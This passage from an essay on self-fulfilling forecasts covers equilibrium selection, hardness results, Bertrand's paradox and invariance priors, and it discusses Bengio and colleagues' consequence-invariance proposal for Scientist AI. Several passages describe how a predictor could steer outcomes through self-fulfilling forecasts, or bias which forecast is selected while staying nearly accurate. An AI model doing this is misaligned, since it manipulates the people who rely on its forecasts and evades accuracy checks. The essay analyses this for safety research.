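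Linking also changes the basin weights. If the newspaper draws a separate uniform starting forecast for each of two linked banks, the average lies below 0.6 with probability 0.68. For ten banks, the probability is 0.86. The low answer therefore gains weight as the group grows, even though depositors respond to the average in the same way. The order of revision also affects the final forecasts. Starting from forecasts of 0 for the first bank and 1 for the second, a newspaper that revises both at once gets 0.476 for each and ends at 0.1. If it revises them in turn, starting with the first bank's, it gets 0.476 and then 0.759, and both forecasts eventually rise to 0.9.

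### Reasons for unequal weights from game theory

A consistent set of forecasts about many people is closely related to a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) studies forecasts of what each agent will do, assuming that agents trust the forecast completely and are never indifferent between actions. The self-fulfilling forecasts are then exactly the strict Nash equilibria, in which anyone who changed only their own choice would do worse. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the fixed points of a single probability forecast are also equilibria of a game, in which one player chooses p to match q and the other chooses q to match f(p).

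Economists have long asked which of several equilibria people will reach, and their answers could justify unequal weights. Suppose each of two depositors gets 7 for withdrawing, and for waiting gets 10 if the other also waits and nothing otherwise. There are two equilibria, one where both withdraw (a run) and one where both wait. In a symmetric game like this, the criterion of risk dominance selects the action that does better against someone equally likely to do either. Waiting then pays 5 on average, less than the 7 from withdrawing, so risk dominance selects the run, even though both depositors would be better off waiting. The run also has the larger basin. Waiting is worthwhile only if the other depositor waits with probability above 0.7, so 70 per cent of possible beliefs lead to withdrawal. Weighting by basin size would give the run a weight of 0.7, while risk dominance gives it a weight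 of 1.

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) gives a mechanism behind this criterion. People in a population move towards whichever strategy is doing better, but occasionally make random mistakes. The stochastically stable states are those in which the population still spends a positive share of its time as mistakes become extremely rare. In symmetric two-by-two games with two strict equilibria, only the risk-dominant equilibrium is stochastically stable. If a hundred depositors play the game above, each erring with a small probability ε, about 30 must err at once to start a run when everyone is waiting, but about 70 must err at once to end one. These events have probabilities of the order of ε³⁰ and ε⁷⁰, so the population spends nearly all its time in the run.

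The result depends on how mistakes occur. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, show that rare mistakes narrow down the equilibria only if one restricts how mistake rates vary across states. If depositors err with probability ε³ while everyone is waiting and ε during a run, the probability of leaving the waiting equilibrium is of order ε⁹⁰ and that of leaving the run is of order ε⁷⁰, so waiting is selected instead. *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities* restates the finding for two-by-two coordination games, where suitable mistake rates can select either strict equilibrium.

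Different learning processes also favour different equilibria. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (Yang and Wu, 2025) models players who test their beliefs about one another against what they observe, and who are more likely to experiment when their payoffs are low. An equilibrium that leaves somebody badly off is therefore easy to disrupt, and in the long run play favours approximate equilibria in which the worst-off player does as well as possible. For the two depositors, this process favours waiting, which is the opposite of the risk-dominant choice. Each player's readiness to experiment depends on a function of their payoff, and if one player's function consistently gives lower values than the others', the process favours that player.

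These theories describe what people do when nobody coordinates them, whereas a trusted public forecast coordinates them. They can justify unequal weights if the aim is to leave outcomes about as likely as they would have been without the forecaster. They offer little help if the aim is to avoid favouring any outcome, because whoever chooses the model of mistakes or learning largely chooses the equilibrium.

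### Listing all the candidates, or drawing without a list

For a single question, finding the candidates is usually manageable. A forecaster who works in whole percentages can evaluate f at all 101 values. On finer grids, finding one fixed point takes far fewer evaluations than showing that there are no others. *Computations and Complexities of Tarski's Fixed Points and Supermodular Games* (Dang, Qi and Ye, 2020) shows this for reaction functions that never fall as the forecast rises. With N possible values, binary search finds one fixed point in about log₂ N evaluations, or 20 for a million values, but ruling out a second takes about N. The paper's example is a function with f(0) = 0 and f(x) = x − 1 everywhere else, except perhaps at one hidden value where f(x) = x. Evaluating f at any other value gives the same result whether or not the exception exists, and searching in random order does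 not help much.

That function stays only one grid step from the diagonal, and real reactions may stay farther from it. If f(p) differs from p by 0.02 and the slope of f never exceeds 1.25 in absolute value, f has no fixed point within about 0.009 of p. A forecaster who knows a bound on the slope can therefore rule out whole intervals at once.

When questions are linked, the number of possible joint forecasts multiplies, but the smallest and largest self-fulfilling ones can still be easy to find. Both exist if raising a forecast never lowers any of the probabilities, as described in *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (2019). Re-forecasting repeatedly from the lowest possible values reaches the smallest in at most about dN rounds, for d questions with N possible values each. For a hundred banks and forecasts in whole percentages, that is about 10,000 rounds.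 Starting from the highest values instead reaches the largest. If the two are the same, there is only one candidate and no need for a draw.

If they disagree, counting the self-fulfilling forecasts between them may be infeasible. Dang and colleagues show this by encoding 3-SAT, a logical puzzle that asks whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a given formula, in a reaction function. They number the assignments from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 and set f(i) = i if assignment i satisfies the formula and f(i) = i − 1 if it doesn't. The value −1 is a fixed point by construction, so any second fixed point is a solution to the puzzle. Finding a second one is therefore NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. For one bank, the construction would need forecasts with impractically many digits, but a joint forecast of "high"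 or "low" for a hundred linked questions already has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values.

Dang and colleagues do not discuss random draws, but their construction implies that a fast device for drawing uniformly from all fixed points of any reaction function would also be a fast randomized method for 3-SAT. If a 3-SAT formula has k solutions, the function built from it has k + 1 fixed points, so a uniform draw returns a solution with probability k/(k + 1), which is at least one half whenever a solution exists. Twenty independent draws would then all miss with probability less than one in a million. Allowing approximately uniform draws would not make the task easier, because a device that gave every fixed point at least half its equal share would still find a solution at least a quarter of the time.

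Similar hardness results hold for games. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, turn a formula into a symmetric two-player game with one equilibrium for each solution, plus one that always exists. Telling whether a game has a second equilibrium is therefore NP-hard, and counting equilibria is as hard as counting the solutions. Knowing several equilibria doesn't make it easy to tell whether there are more. For any fixed k of at least 1, Bilò and Mavronicolas (2019), in *The Complexity of Computational Problems about Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Win-Lose Games*, prove it NP-hard to decide whether there are at least k + 1, even in symmetric games where every payoff is 0 or 1. *Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium* (2011) shows that approximate versions of such questions, which allow a tolerance, are as hard as finding a fully connected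 group hidden in a large random network, which is also thought to be hard. These results apply less directly to forecasts, because in many of these equilibria players randomize between actions with the same expected payoff, and a forecast gives them no reason to randomize in the predicted proportions.

These are all worst-case results, and many cases are easier. Twenty unrelated banks have about 3.5 billion joint candidates, but a separate draw for each bank picks uniformly among them without listing them all. For a large group of linked questions, though, a forecaster usually cannot certify that a draw was uniform over all self-fulfilling forecasts, even if nobody omits any on purpose. The forecaster can claim only that it was uniform over the candidates found by a stated search, so the choice of search affects each candidate's chance of being drawn. For example, a search that re-forecasts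 from a hundred random starts misses the unstable points, and it has a 37 per cent chance of missing a candidate whose basin covers 1 per cent of the starting distribution.

This is a practical argument for basin weights. To draw by basin, the newspaper needs only one random starting forecast and a computer that revises it until it settles. If it settles, the result has the right probability even though nobody knows the other candidates. *Swim till You Sink* used simulations to approximate the distribution over end states for quite large games. However, re-forecasting can cycle without settling, and it can be extremely slow, since each revision in the 3-SAT example moves the forecast by only one step among 2ⁿ. Someone still has to choose the starting distribution and the revision rule.

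## Choosing a measure when self-fulfilling forecasts form a continuum

If the graph of f runs along the diagonal for a stretch instead of crossing it, every forecast on that stretch is self-fulfilling, because the audience's response makes it true. There are then too many candidates to list.

The depositors of a second bank hear a rumour each morning, whose strength u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A higher printed forecast makes them react to weaker rumours. After a forecast of p, they withdraw if u is above 1 − p, so the probability of a run is p. However, the strongest 1 per cent of rumours cause a run whatever the newspaper prints, and emergency lending stops any run that starts from a rumour weaker than 0.5. The reaction function is therefore 0.01 for forecasts below 0.01, p for forecasts between 0.01 and 0.5, and 0.5 for forecasts above 0.5.

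An exact continuum like this should be rare. In the random reaction functions that Oesterheld and colleagues study, the distribution of f(p) at each fixed p is smooth enough that f(p) has zero probability of equalling p. Since there are only countably many fractions and every interval contains one, the probability that f(p) = p throughout some interval is also zero.

Near-continua are more plausible. Suppose people react to forecasts about the first bank in almost the way that makes them true, so that the error term in its reaction function shrinks from 1.5 to 0.1:

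f(p) = p − 0.1(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

There are still only three exact fixed points, but for practical purposes the newspaper has a continuum to choose from. If it prints whole percentages and accepts an error of half a percentage point, all of the 101 possible forecasts pass except 0. For example, printing 0.3 leads to a run with probability 0.2964, and distinguishing those two figures at two standard errors would take about 65,000 independent cases.

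### Three uniform draws from one interval

If the newspaper draws "uniformly" from the second bank's interval, 0.01 to 0.5, it has to specify the scale on which the draw is uniform.

If the forecast is drawn uniformly on the probability scale, it has an 18 per cent chance of being below 0.1, because those forecasts take up 0.09 of a total length of 0.49. Whichever forecast is drawn becomes the actual probability of a run, so the overall probability of a run is the average forecast, which is the midpoint, 0.255.

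The arcsine scale replaces p with θ = arcsin √p. The interval then runs from 0.100 to 0.785, and the forecast 0.1 sits at 0.322. The chance of drawing a forecast below 0.1 is

(0.322 − 0.100)/(0.785 − 0.100) = 0.32,

and the average of p = sin²θ over the interval is 0.208.

The log-odds scale replaces p with ln(p/(1 − p)). The interval now runs from −4.595 to 0, and a forecast of 0.1 becomes −2.197. The chance of drawing a forecast below 0.1 is (4.595 − 2.197)/4.595, or 0.52. The average forecast is ln 1.98/ln 99, or 0.149.

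| Scale on which the draw is uniform | Density in p, up to a constant | Chance of a forecast below 0.1 | Median forecast | Overall probability of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 | 0.18 | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| Arcsine | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 0.32 | 0.184 | 0.208 |
| Log-odds | 1/(p(1 − p)) | 0.52 | 0.091 | 0.149 |

Across a thousand unrelated banks of this kind, the newspaper should expect about 255 runs with the first draw and 149 with the last, so its choice of scale affects how many runs occur.

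Each scale has an advantage. Equal steps in probability add the same amount to the expected number of runs. Equal steps on the arcsine scale are about equally hard to detect in a record of outcomes, because the scale adjusts for the larger sampling error of frequencies near 0.5 than of those near 0.01. Equal steps in log-odds multiply the odds by the same factor, so a move from 0.01 to 0.02 is about as large as a move from 0.33 to 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues measure forecasting errors both as plain distances and in log-odds, and suggest that log-odds may be more useful because plain distance makes every error near 0 or 1 look small.

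There are other options too, because every continuous distribution is uniform on the scale given by its own cumulative probabilities. Requiring a uniform distribution therefore excludes no continuous distribution until someone specifies the scale. Someone allowed to choose the scale after seeing the interval can put the overall probability of a run anywhere between 0.01 and 0.5.

### Indifference and Bertrand's chords

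The appeal of a uniform draw comes from the principle of indifference, a rule that John Maynard Keynes named. It assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when nobody knows of a reason to favour one over another. In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published problems in which this rule gives contradictory answers. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, analyses the best known of them, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in that circle. A chord is longer than the side exactly when its midpoint lies less than half a radius from the centre. The probability depends on how one picks the chord:

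- If the midpoint's distance from the centre is uniform along a radius, the probability is 1/2.
- If the midpoint is uniform over the area of the circle, the probability is 1/4, because the inner disc has a quarter of the area.
- If one end of the chord is fixed and its direction is uniform, the probability is 1/3, because 60 of the 180 possible degrees give a long chord.

The chords are the same each time, just as the forecasts between 0.01 and 0.5 are the same on all three scales.

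Philosophers disagree about what Bertrand's paradox shows. Marinoff (1994), in *A Resolution of Bertrand's Paradox*, attributes it to the question's vague wording and argues that clearly stated versions avoid the contradiction. Shackel (2007), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, calls this the Distinction strategy and argues that Marinoff's use of it fails. Shackel says the only alternative is to show that the original question has one right answer. Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, read the example as a proof that "labelling invariance" fails, which means, roughly, that renaming the possible cases can change their probabilities.

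Holding a draw does not settle this dispute. Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, points out that dice and coins have unambiguous probabilities because people build and throw them in a way that makes the outcomes equally likely. A newspaper can likewise build a device that produces a number between 0 and 1, with intervals of equal length equally likely. But it still needs a rule that turns the number into a forecast, and the fairness of the device is no evidence that this rule is neutral. If the device produces 0.5, the newspaper prints 0.255, 0.184 or 0.091, depending on the scale.

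A selection measure also differs from the starting distributions that statisticians choose by the principle of indifference, because data cannot correct it. A statistician who starts with a poor distribution for an unknown probability can usually correct it as data come in, but the newspaper has no unknown value to learn about. Each forecast it draws comes true, so a record of a thousand banks would fit whichever draw the newspaper had used, log-odds or plain uniform.

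### What invariance can settle

One response to the problem of scale is to seek a rule that gives the same answer on every scale. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed giving a positive quantity s a density proportional to 1/s, because the rule then has the same form for s, its square or any other power. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, calls this a step in the right direction but notes that it does not extend to more general changes of scale. For example, on the interval from 0.01 to 0.5, a density proportional to 1/p gives an overall run probability of 0.125. If the newspaper instead applies the rule to the bank's probability of survival, 1 − p, the probability of a run becomes 0.283.

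Jeffreys also gave a general rule that avoids this conflict. It makes the density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply data distinguish one value of the unknown from nearby values. For a single yes-or-no observation, the Fisher information is 1/(p(1 − p)), so the rule gives the arcsine measure. A newspaper that applies the rule to log-odds draws its forecast from the same distribution as one that applies it to probabilities.

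The rule therefore guarantees agreement between people who use different scales, but only if they have the same experiment in mind. Suppose the newspaper's auditors observe banks one at a time until the first run, instead of observing a fixed number of banks. The Fisher information is then 1/(p²(1 − p)), and the rule gives a density proportional to 1/(p√(1 − p)). The chance of drawing a forecast below 0.1 rises from 0.32 to 0.56, and the probability of a run falls from 0.208 to 0.136. It is hard to see why the auditors' plan for collecting data should affect how many banks fail when the depositors, their reactions and the candidate forecasts are all unchanged.

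Jaynes instead used the problem's symmetries. Bertrand's question does not specify the circle's orientation, size or position, so Jaynes argued that the answer should not depend on them. Independence from orientation means the density of midpoints can depend only on their distance r from the centre. Independence from size narrows it to a density per unit of area proportional to r^(q−2), for some constant q. Independence from position then requires q = 1, which gives the answer 1/2. Jaynes threw straws at a circle on the floor, and the results agreed with that answer.

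Drory shows that the same three symmetries can produce each of Bertrand's answers, because what a symmetry requires depends on how one selects the chord. When someone throws a long straw and the circle is moved, the same line cuts the circle in a different place. When someone balances a stick on the circle's edge and lets it fall, the moved circle must still pass through the point where the stick stands. The symmetry conditions then give a probability of 1/3 that the chord is longer than the triangle's side. Drory tried this 700 times. The stick fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of those chords were longer, a share of 0.339. Symmetry can therefore determine the right distribution for a given procedure, but not which procedure to use.

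A symmetry argument also supports the log-odds draw. Its density is the only one that keeps its form when every forecast's odds are multiplied by the same factor, as happens when new evidence arrives. Jaeger, in *A Representation Theorem and Applications*, uses an invariance argument to justify this density, known as Haldane's prior, as a description of complete ignorance about a probability. But the second bank's interval doesn't have this symmetry, because doubling the odds moves it to between about 0.02 and 0.67. The draw is impossible without end points, since the density has infinite total weight near 0 and near 1, and the run probability it gives depends heavily on where they are. Moving the lower end from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces that probability from 0.149 to 0.100, and moving it to one in a million reduces it to 0.050. Under the plain uniform draw, the run probability barely changes,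 from 0.255 to 0.25.

Maximizing entropy, which means choosing the most spread-out distribution that fits the available information, also requires choosing a measure. For a continuous quantity, Jaynes defines entropy relative to a reference measure, and if only the end points are known, the resulting distribution is that same measure. Shackel and Rowbottom (2019), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, find that the method handles the chord problem no better than the principle of indifference does.

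Symmetry helps when it maps the set of candidates onto itself. Suppose the candidates run from 0.25 to 0.75, and nothing in the problem distinguishes the event from its absence. Swapping the two turns each forecast p into 1 − p and leaves the interval unchanged. Any measure that is also unchanged by the swap gives the event an overall probability of 1/2, and all three scales in the table produce such a measure. The chance of drawing a forecast between 0.4 and 0.6 still depends on the scale, and is 0.40, 0.38 or 0.37. A bank run lacks this symmetry, because a run and its absence differ in ways that matter to depositors.

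### Isolated points, intervals and curves

A publisher who has chosen a scale may still lack a complete selection measure. Suppose the second bank loses its emergency lending, and f now rises above the diagonal after 0.5 and comes back down through it at 0.9. The candidates are the interval from 0.01 to 0.5 and the single point 0.9. A point has no length, so a draw by length never selects 0.9, even if the interval shrinks to 0.0999 to 0.1001.

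Restricting forecasts to a grid only hides the problem, because the isolated forecast's chance of being chosen then depends on how finely the newspaper prints its forecasts. In whole percentages, there are 50 candidates in the interval and one outside it, at 0.9, which gets a weight of about 2 per cent. In tenths of a percentage point, its weight falls to 0.2 per cent, although nothing about the bank has changed.

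The newspaper could instead draw one of the separate pieces first, with equal chances, and then a forecast within that piece. If the draw within the interval is uniform on the probability scale, 0.9 gets a weight of one half and the probability of a run is 0.578. But the number of pieces is as sensitive to small changes as the number of nearly identical points on a finite list. If f leaves the diagonal between 0.2 and 0.201, the interval splits in two, the weight on 0.9 falls to one third, and the probability of a run falls to 0.452.

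Basin weights cover both points and intervals, because a revision process that starts from a random forecast can end at either. If f keeps rising, all starting forecasts above 0.5 lead to 0.9, so that point gets a weight of one half when the starting forecast is drawn uniformly. Forecasts inside the interval stay where they are. The slope of f is 1 there, so revision neither removes nor enlarges a small error.

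Revision can also concentrate weight at the ends of an interval. Bengio and colleagues use an example in which f(p) is p clipped to the range from 1/4 to 3/4. One revision moves every starting forecast below 1/4 up to 1/4 and every one above 3/4 down to 3/4, and further revisions change nothing. If the starting forecast is drawn uniformly, each end point receives a weight of 1/4, and the remaining half is spread evenly between them. If it is drawn from an arcsine distribution, each end point receives a third, and the remaining third lies between them. For the second bank with its emergency lending, a uniform start puts half the weight on 0.5 and gives a run probability of 0.375, which is higher than under any of the three direct draws.

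Linked questions add a further complication because the candidates can form a curve in a space of joint forecasts. Suppose the two banks that lend to each other now each face a run with a probability equal to the average of the two printed forecasts, as long as that average is between 0.01 and 0.5. The two forecasts in a consistent pair are then equal, so the consistent pairs form a diagonal line with no area in the square of possible pairs.

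The newspaper might try to get around this by drawing pairs uniformly from the square until it finds one that is nearly right. The result depends on what "nearly" means. If it allows an error of a fixed number of percentage points, the accepted pairs form a band of constant width along the line, and the average forecast is 0.255. If it allows an error of a fixed percentage of the true risk, the band widens as the risk grows, and the average forecast is 0.333. The chance of a forecast below 0.1 is 0.18 with the first tolerance and 0.04 with the second. Making the tolerance smaller doesn't remove the difference. This is an example of the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. Conditioning on a set of probability zero has no definite meaning until one specifies how to approach the set.

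### Letting a small disturbance choose

Since a slight change in f usually destroys a continuum, one might let a random disturbance do the choosing. The newspaper would add a little noise to its estimate of f, look for the fixed points that remain, and print one of them. Even a tiny disturbance is enough, as the pull that Oesterheld and colleagues use in their first proposition illustrates. With a pull of strength α towards a forecast p*, f(p) = p becomes

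f(p) = (1 − α)p + αp*.

For any α above 0, p* is the only fixed point. With α = 0.01, the pull changes f by less than half a percentage point between 0.01 and 0.5, but it can make any forecast in that interval the only fixed point, depending on the choice of p*.

The size of the noise therefore hardly matters, but its form matters a great deal:

- **A pull towards a random target** selects the target, so the distribution of targets is the selection measure under another name.
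- **A constant shift up or down** removes every candidate except one end of the interval. For the second bank, an upward shift leaves only 0.5 and a downward shift leaves only 0.01. If both are equally likely, the probability of a run is 0.255, but the newspaper never prints anything between the two ends.
- **Independent errors at each point of a grid** make the estimated f cross the diagonal wherever neighbouring errors have opposite signs. If positive and negative errors are equally likely, a crossing is as likely in one gap between grid points as in any other. Picking one crossing at random then gives a draw that is uniform on the scale on which the grid points are evenly spaced.

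In each case, making the noise smaller doesn't change the distribution over candidates. Choosing the noise still amounts to choosing a scale.

Small irregularities in the real f would not settle the choice, even if they left only a few exact fixed points, because the newspaper cannot measure f finely enough to find those points. The errors in its estimate of f would instead determine which forecast it selects. If a trained predictor produces that estimate, the predictor could control the selection while keeping every estimate within half a percentage point of the truth.

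### Symmetries of the future

Bengio and colleagues use symmetry differently, as a condition on the predictor. LawZero, the organisation developing their proposal, explains the worry in its introduction, *The Case for Scientist AI*, with the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. To prevent this, the training signal must not depend on the consequences of the predictor's answers. The formal version of this requirement, consequence-invariance, defines what it would mean for a predictor to have no preference between outcomes.

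The definition starts with a set of possible worlds and a prior, which assigns probabilities to them before the data come in. A consequence shuffling σ is a reversible relabelling of the worlds that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior probability of every event. For example, σ might reverse the result of every future coin toss. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

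for every such σ, every question y and every context x for which it can answer both versions. If the prior cannot tell two futures apart, the predictor has to treat them alike. Bengio and colleagues prove that the ideal Bayesian predictor, which only updates the prior on the data, always meets this condition. A predictor that gives the same answer to everything meets it too, so the condition says nothing about accuracy.

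Their main example shows how the condition limits steering through a continuum of self-fulfilling forecasts. A marker moves one step left or right along the integers in each round. Before each move, a predictor announces a probability q that the marker will go right, and the true probability is q clipped to the range from 1/4 to 3/4. (The published formula appears to have an inequality reversed, which would make 1/2 the only self-fulfilling forecast. The version given here is the one consistent with the surrounding text.) Any announcement between 1/4 and 3/4 is correct, so a predictor could steer the marker to position 5 without making a false forecast, by announcing 3/4 whenever the marker was to the left of 5 and 1/4 whenever it was to the right.

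Now let σ swap left and right by reversing all the random bits that drive the marker and replacing each announcement q with 1 − q. If all announcements are equally likely under the prior, σ leaves the prior unchanged. A consequence-invariant predictor's probabilities of a move to the right from positions z and −z must then add up to 1. The predictor that steers towards 5 breaks this rule, since it announces 3/4 at both 2 and −2. At position 0 the forecast must be 1/2 by symmetry, so no random draw from the continuum is needed.

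The rule still permits steering towards 0, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, because a pull towards 0 is mirror-symmetric. A predictor that always announces a probability of 3/4 for the step towards 0, and 1/2 when the marker is at 0, keeps the marker within one step of 0 for seven ninths of the time. If it announced 1/2 everywhere, its forecasts would be just as correct, but the marker would typically be about 100 steps from 0 after 10,000 rounds.

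The result also depends on the prior over announcements. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, saying that their choice of a uniform prior is what makes the mirror swap a valid symmetry. If the prior were certain that the system would announce one particular set of self-fulfilling forecasts, the ideal Bayesian predictor would announce them too and still count as consequence-invariant, even if those forecasts steered the marker to 5. They conclude that any definition of invariance that the ideal predictor satisfies must depend on the prior.

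The problem of scale returns when self-fulfilling forecasts form a continuum. Bengio and colleagues include among the valid shufflings relabellings of self-fulfilling forecasts that have equal prior probability. On a continuum each individual forecast has probability zero, so one has to compare ranges, and ranges that are equal on one scale are unequal on another. Their setup avoids this by storing announcements with a fixed number of binary digits and treating all possible values as equally likely, which amounts to choosing the plain probability scale. In the marker example the choice of scale does little harm, because the arcsine and log-odds scales respect the same mirror swap. The second bank's interval has no such swap, so the condition does not narrow down the choice between 0.01 and 0.5.

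A second example doesn't depend on the prior over announcements. The marker moves around a ring of K positions, and after the predictor is deployed, a random offset makes every starting position equally likely. Changing the offset is a valid shuffling that alters only random bits, not the announcements. A consequence-invariant predictor therefore can't distinguish between offsets, so it can't drive the marker towards any particular position. It may still announce 3/4 everywhere, which moves the marker round the ring at an average of half a step per round, because the offset doesn't randomize the direction of travel. Adding the mirror symmetry rules out a constant drift and leaves only the announcement 1/2, but this brings back the assumption about the prior.

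In practice the condition applies to training more than to the finished predictor. Bengio and colleagues expect a new network to violate it at first, so they require only that training treat a predictor and its shuffled version alike. If the initial networks are also symmetric on average, training is as likely to produce a predictor that favours the right as one that favours the left. This in effect picks one of the two preferences at random, but only once for the whole model, so the same preference could influence every answer it gives.

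The random offset is also hard to use outside such examples. It works because the positions on the ring differ only in their labels, which a random number can scramble after the predictor is in place. A newspaper cannot scramble "run" and "no run", because its readers have to know which one it is forecasting.

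## Forecasts that are right only on average

Every forecast that the newspaper has drawn so far is correct once printed. If the reaction function jumps over the diagonal, no such forecast exists, and some researchers then ask only that a collection of forecasts be right on average. The phrase "mixed forecast" can therefore refer to three different procedures:

- In an exact draw, a random device picks one self-fulfilling forecast and the newspaper prints it.
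- With an averaged forecast, the newspaper always prints the same number, which is the weighted mean of several candidates.
- With a stable mixture, the newspaper prints one randomly chosen figure, which may be false. Only the collection as a whole has to fit the outcomes it produces.

### Averaging correct forecasts

In the bank example, equal weights on 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 give an average of 0.533. This is correct as a private forecast, because anyone who knows about the draw but hasn't seen its result should expect a run with probability 0.533. Publishing it would make it false, because readers would react to 0.533 itself and not to the three forecasts behind it, and the probability of a run would then be f(0.533), or about 0.517. The error can be larger with other weights. If 0.1 has three times the weight of 0.9 and 0.6 has none, the average is 0.3, and publishing 0.3 leads to a run with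 probability 0.246.

A forecaster could instead choose the collection so that its mean is self-fulfilling. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) defines such an equilibrium for AI agents that play a game repeatedly. Each agent predicts the course of the game, acts on its predictions, and learns from the games that result. In a mixed predictive equilibrium, each agent has a probability distribution over models and averages their predictions before it acts, and no other distribution would predict the resulting games better.

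For the bank, an equal mix of 0.05 and 0.15 qualifies because its mean is 0.1, but an equal mix of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 does not. Weis and colleagues also prove that a single model can replace the distribution if the available models can express every average of their predictions. A newspaper that can print any number meets this condition, so it gains nothing by averaging. Their existence proof assumes continuity, so it doesn't cover reaction functions that jump.

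### When no forecast is self-fulfilling

Suppose a third bank will certainly suffer a run unless the central bank lends to it, and the central bank lends exactly when the published chance of a run is 0.5 or more. No forecast is correct, because any figure below 0.5 makes a run certain and any figure of 0.5 or more prevents one.

The newspaper could toss a fair coin and print either 0.49 or 0.51. Its average forecast is then 0.5, and a run happens half the time. But a run is certain after 0.49 and impossible after 0.51, so each printed figure is wrong by 51 percentage points.

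The value of this average agreement depends on which tests the forecasts must pass. Perdomo states the requirement precisely using test functions. Let p be the printed forecast, and let y be 1 if the run happens and 0 if it does not. For each test function c, the average of c(p)(y − p) must be close to zero. If the only test function is the constant 1, the average forecast just has to match the overall frequency of runs. A newspaper that tossed a coin to choose between printing 0 and printing 1 would pass this test, although every forecast would be as wrong as possible.

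The test c(p) = p detects that newspaper's error, because the average is −0.5. For the mix of 0.49 and 0.51, the same test gives an average of only about −0.005. A test that equals 1 below 0.5 and 0 elsewhere detects the error in this mix, with an average of 0.255. Smooth tests miss the error because they have almost the same value at 0.49 and 0.51.

Perdomo proves that a forecaster can efficiently find randomized predictors that pass large collections of tests, even if the reaction function jumps. The proof adapts methods that work against any sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary chooses. A forecast can pass the tests and still be uninformative. If f(p) = p for every p, always printing 0.5 passes every test, but its expected squared error is 0.25, the highest possible for a self-fulfilling forecast. Always printing 0 or always printing 1 would have no error.

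### Stable mixtures

Reaction functions with jumps are common wherever people act on a cutoff. Schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin that the actual chance of graduating jumps at such a threshold. The paper shows that a forecaster who may randomize over models can always get arbitrarily close to a kind of stability if the loss is convex in the model's parameters.

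Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss of model θ on outcome z, and let D(θ) be the distribution of outcomes after the forecaster has released θ. A distribution μ over models is an ε-stable mixture if

E[ℓ(z; θ)] ≤ E[ℓ(z; θ′)] + ε for every alternative model θ′.

Both sides average over a model θ drawn from μ and then an outcome z drawn from D(θ). So the alternative θ′ has to predict the outcomes that the mixture produced, not the ones that θ′ would have produced itself. If μ puts all its weight on one model and ε is zero, that model is a fixed point of retraining, which means that a developer who fits a new model to the data it produces gets the same model back.

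For a newspaper that prints probabilities and measures its loss by squared error, the definition becomes simpler. The best single alternative is the overall frequency of runs, and the condition reduces to

average of (p − f(p))² ≤ variance of f(p) + ε.

On average, the forecasts must miss the true probabilities by no more than a constant forecast would. For the mix of 0.49 and 0.51, the average squared error is 0.51², or 0.2601, and the variance is 0.25, so the mixture is stable to within 0.0101. Moving both forecasts closer to 0.5 shrinks this excess towards zero but never eliminates it.

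Farina and Perdomo obtain stable mixtures from ordinary online learning. An online algorithm releases a model, observes an outcome, updates the model and repeats. Its regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the loss of the best single model on the same outcomes. (This differs from the regret discussed earlier, which compared a forecast p with f(p).) If the algorithm is deterministic and the loss is bounded, then picking one of its T models uniformly at random gives a mixture that is stable, in expectation, to within

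Regret(T)/T.

The proof splits the mixture's disadvantage against any alternative into two parts. The first is the disadvantage on the outcomes that occurred, which is at most Regret(T)/T by definition. The second is the difference between those outcomes and their expected values, which averages to zero because each outcome comes from the distribution that the current model induces. The proof does not require f to be continuous. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T for convex losses in general, and roughly in proportion to (log T)/T for squared error and logarithmic loss.

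To apply the method to the third bank, suppose the newspaper covers a series of banks identical to it. The newspaper prints 0 for the first one and then always prints the share of earlier banks that suffered a run. Its forecasts are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.429 and so on, alternating between 0.5 and figures just below it. A uniform mixture over the first hundred forecasts is stable to within about 0.025, and one over the first thousand to within about 0.003. But nearly all of the individual forecasts miss the outcome by about 0.5.

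### Why a single stable forecast can be hard to find

If f is continuous, a self-fulfilling forecast exists, and for one question a binary search like the one described earlier finds it quickly. No similar shortcut is known for many linked questions. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that finding even an approximately stable point is PPAD-hard in general. PPAD (polynomial parity arguments on directed graphs) is a class of search problems in which a solution certainly exists, but the proof that it exists doesn't give a fast way to find it.

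The standard example is a huge network of one-way arrows in which each point has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out, so the network consists of paths and loops. Given the start of one path, the task is to find an end. There must be one, because the path cannot loop back on itself and the network is finite. A short program lists the neighbours of any point, but labels of n binary digits allow up to 2ⁿ points, and following the arrows could take that many steps. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD, including finding Nash equilibria in general games. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

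Here, even a first self-fulfilling forecast is hard to find. This differs from the NP-hardness of finding a second, where part of the difficulty is that a second may not exist.

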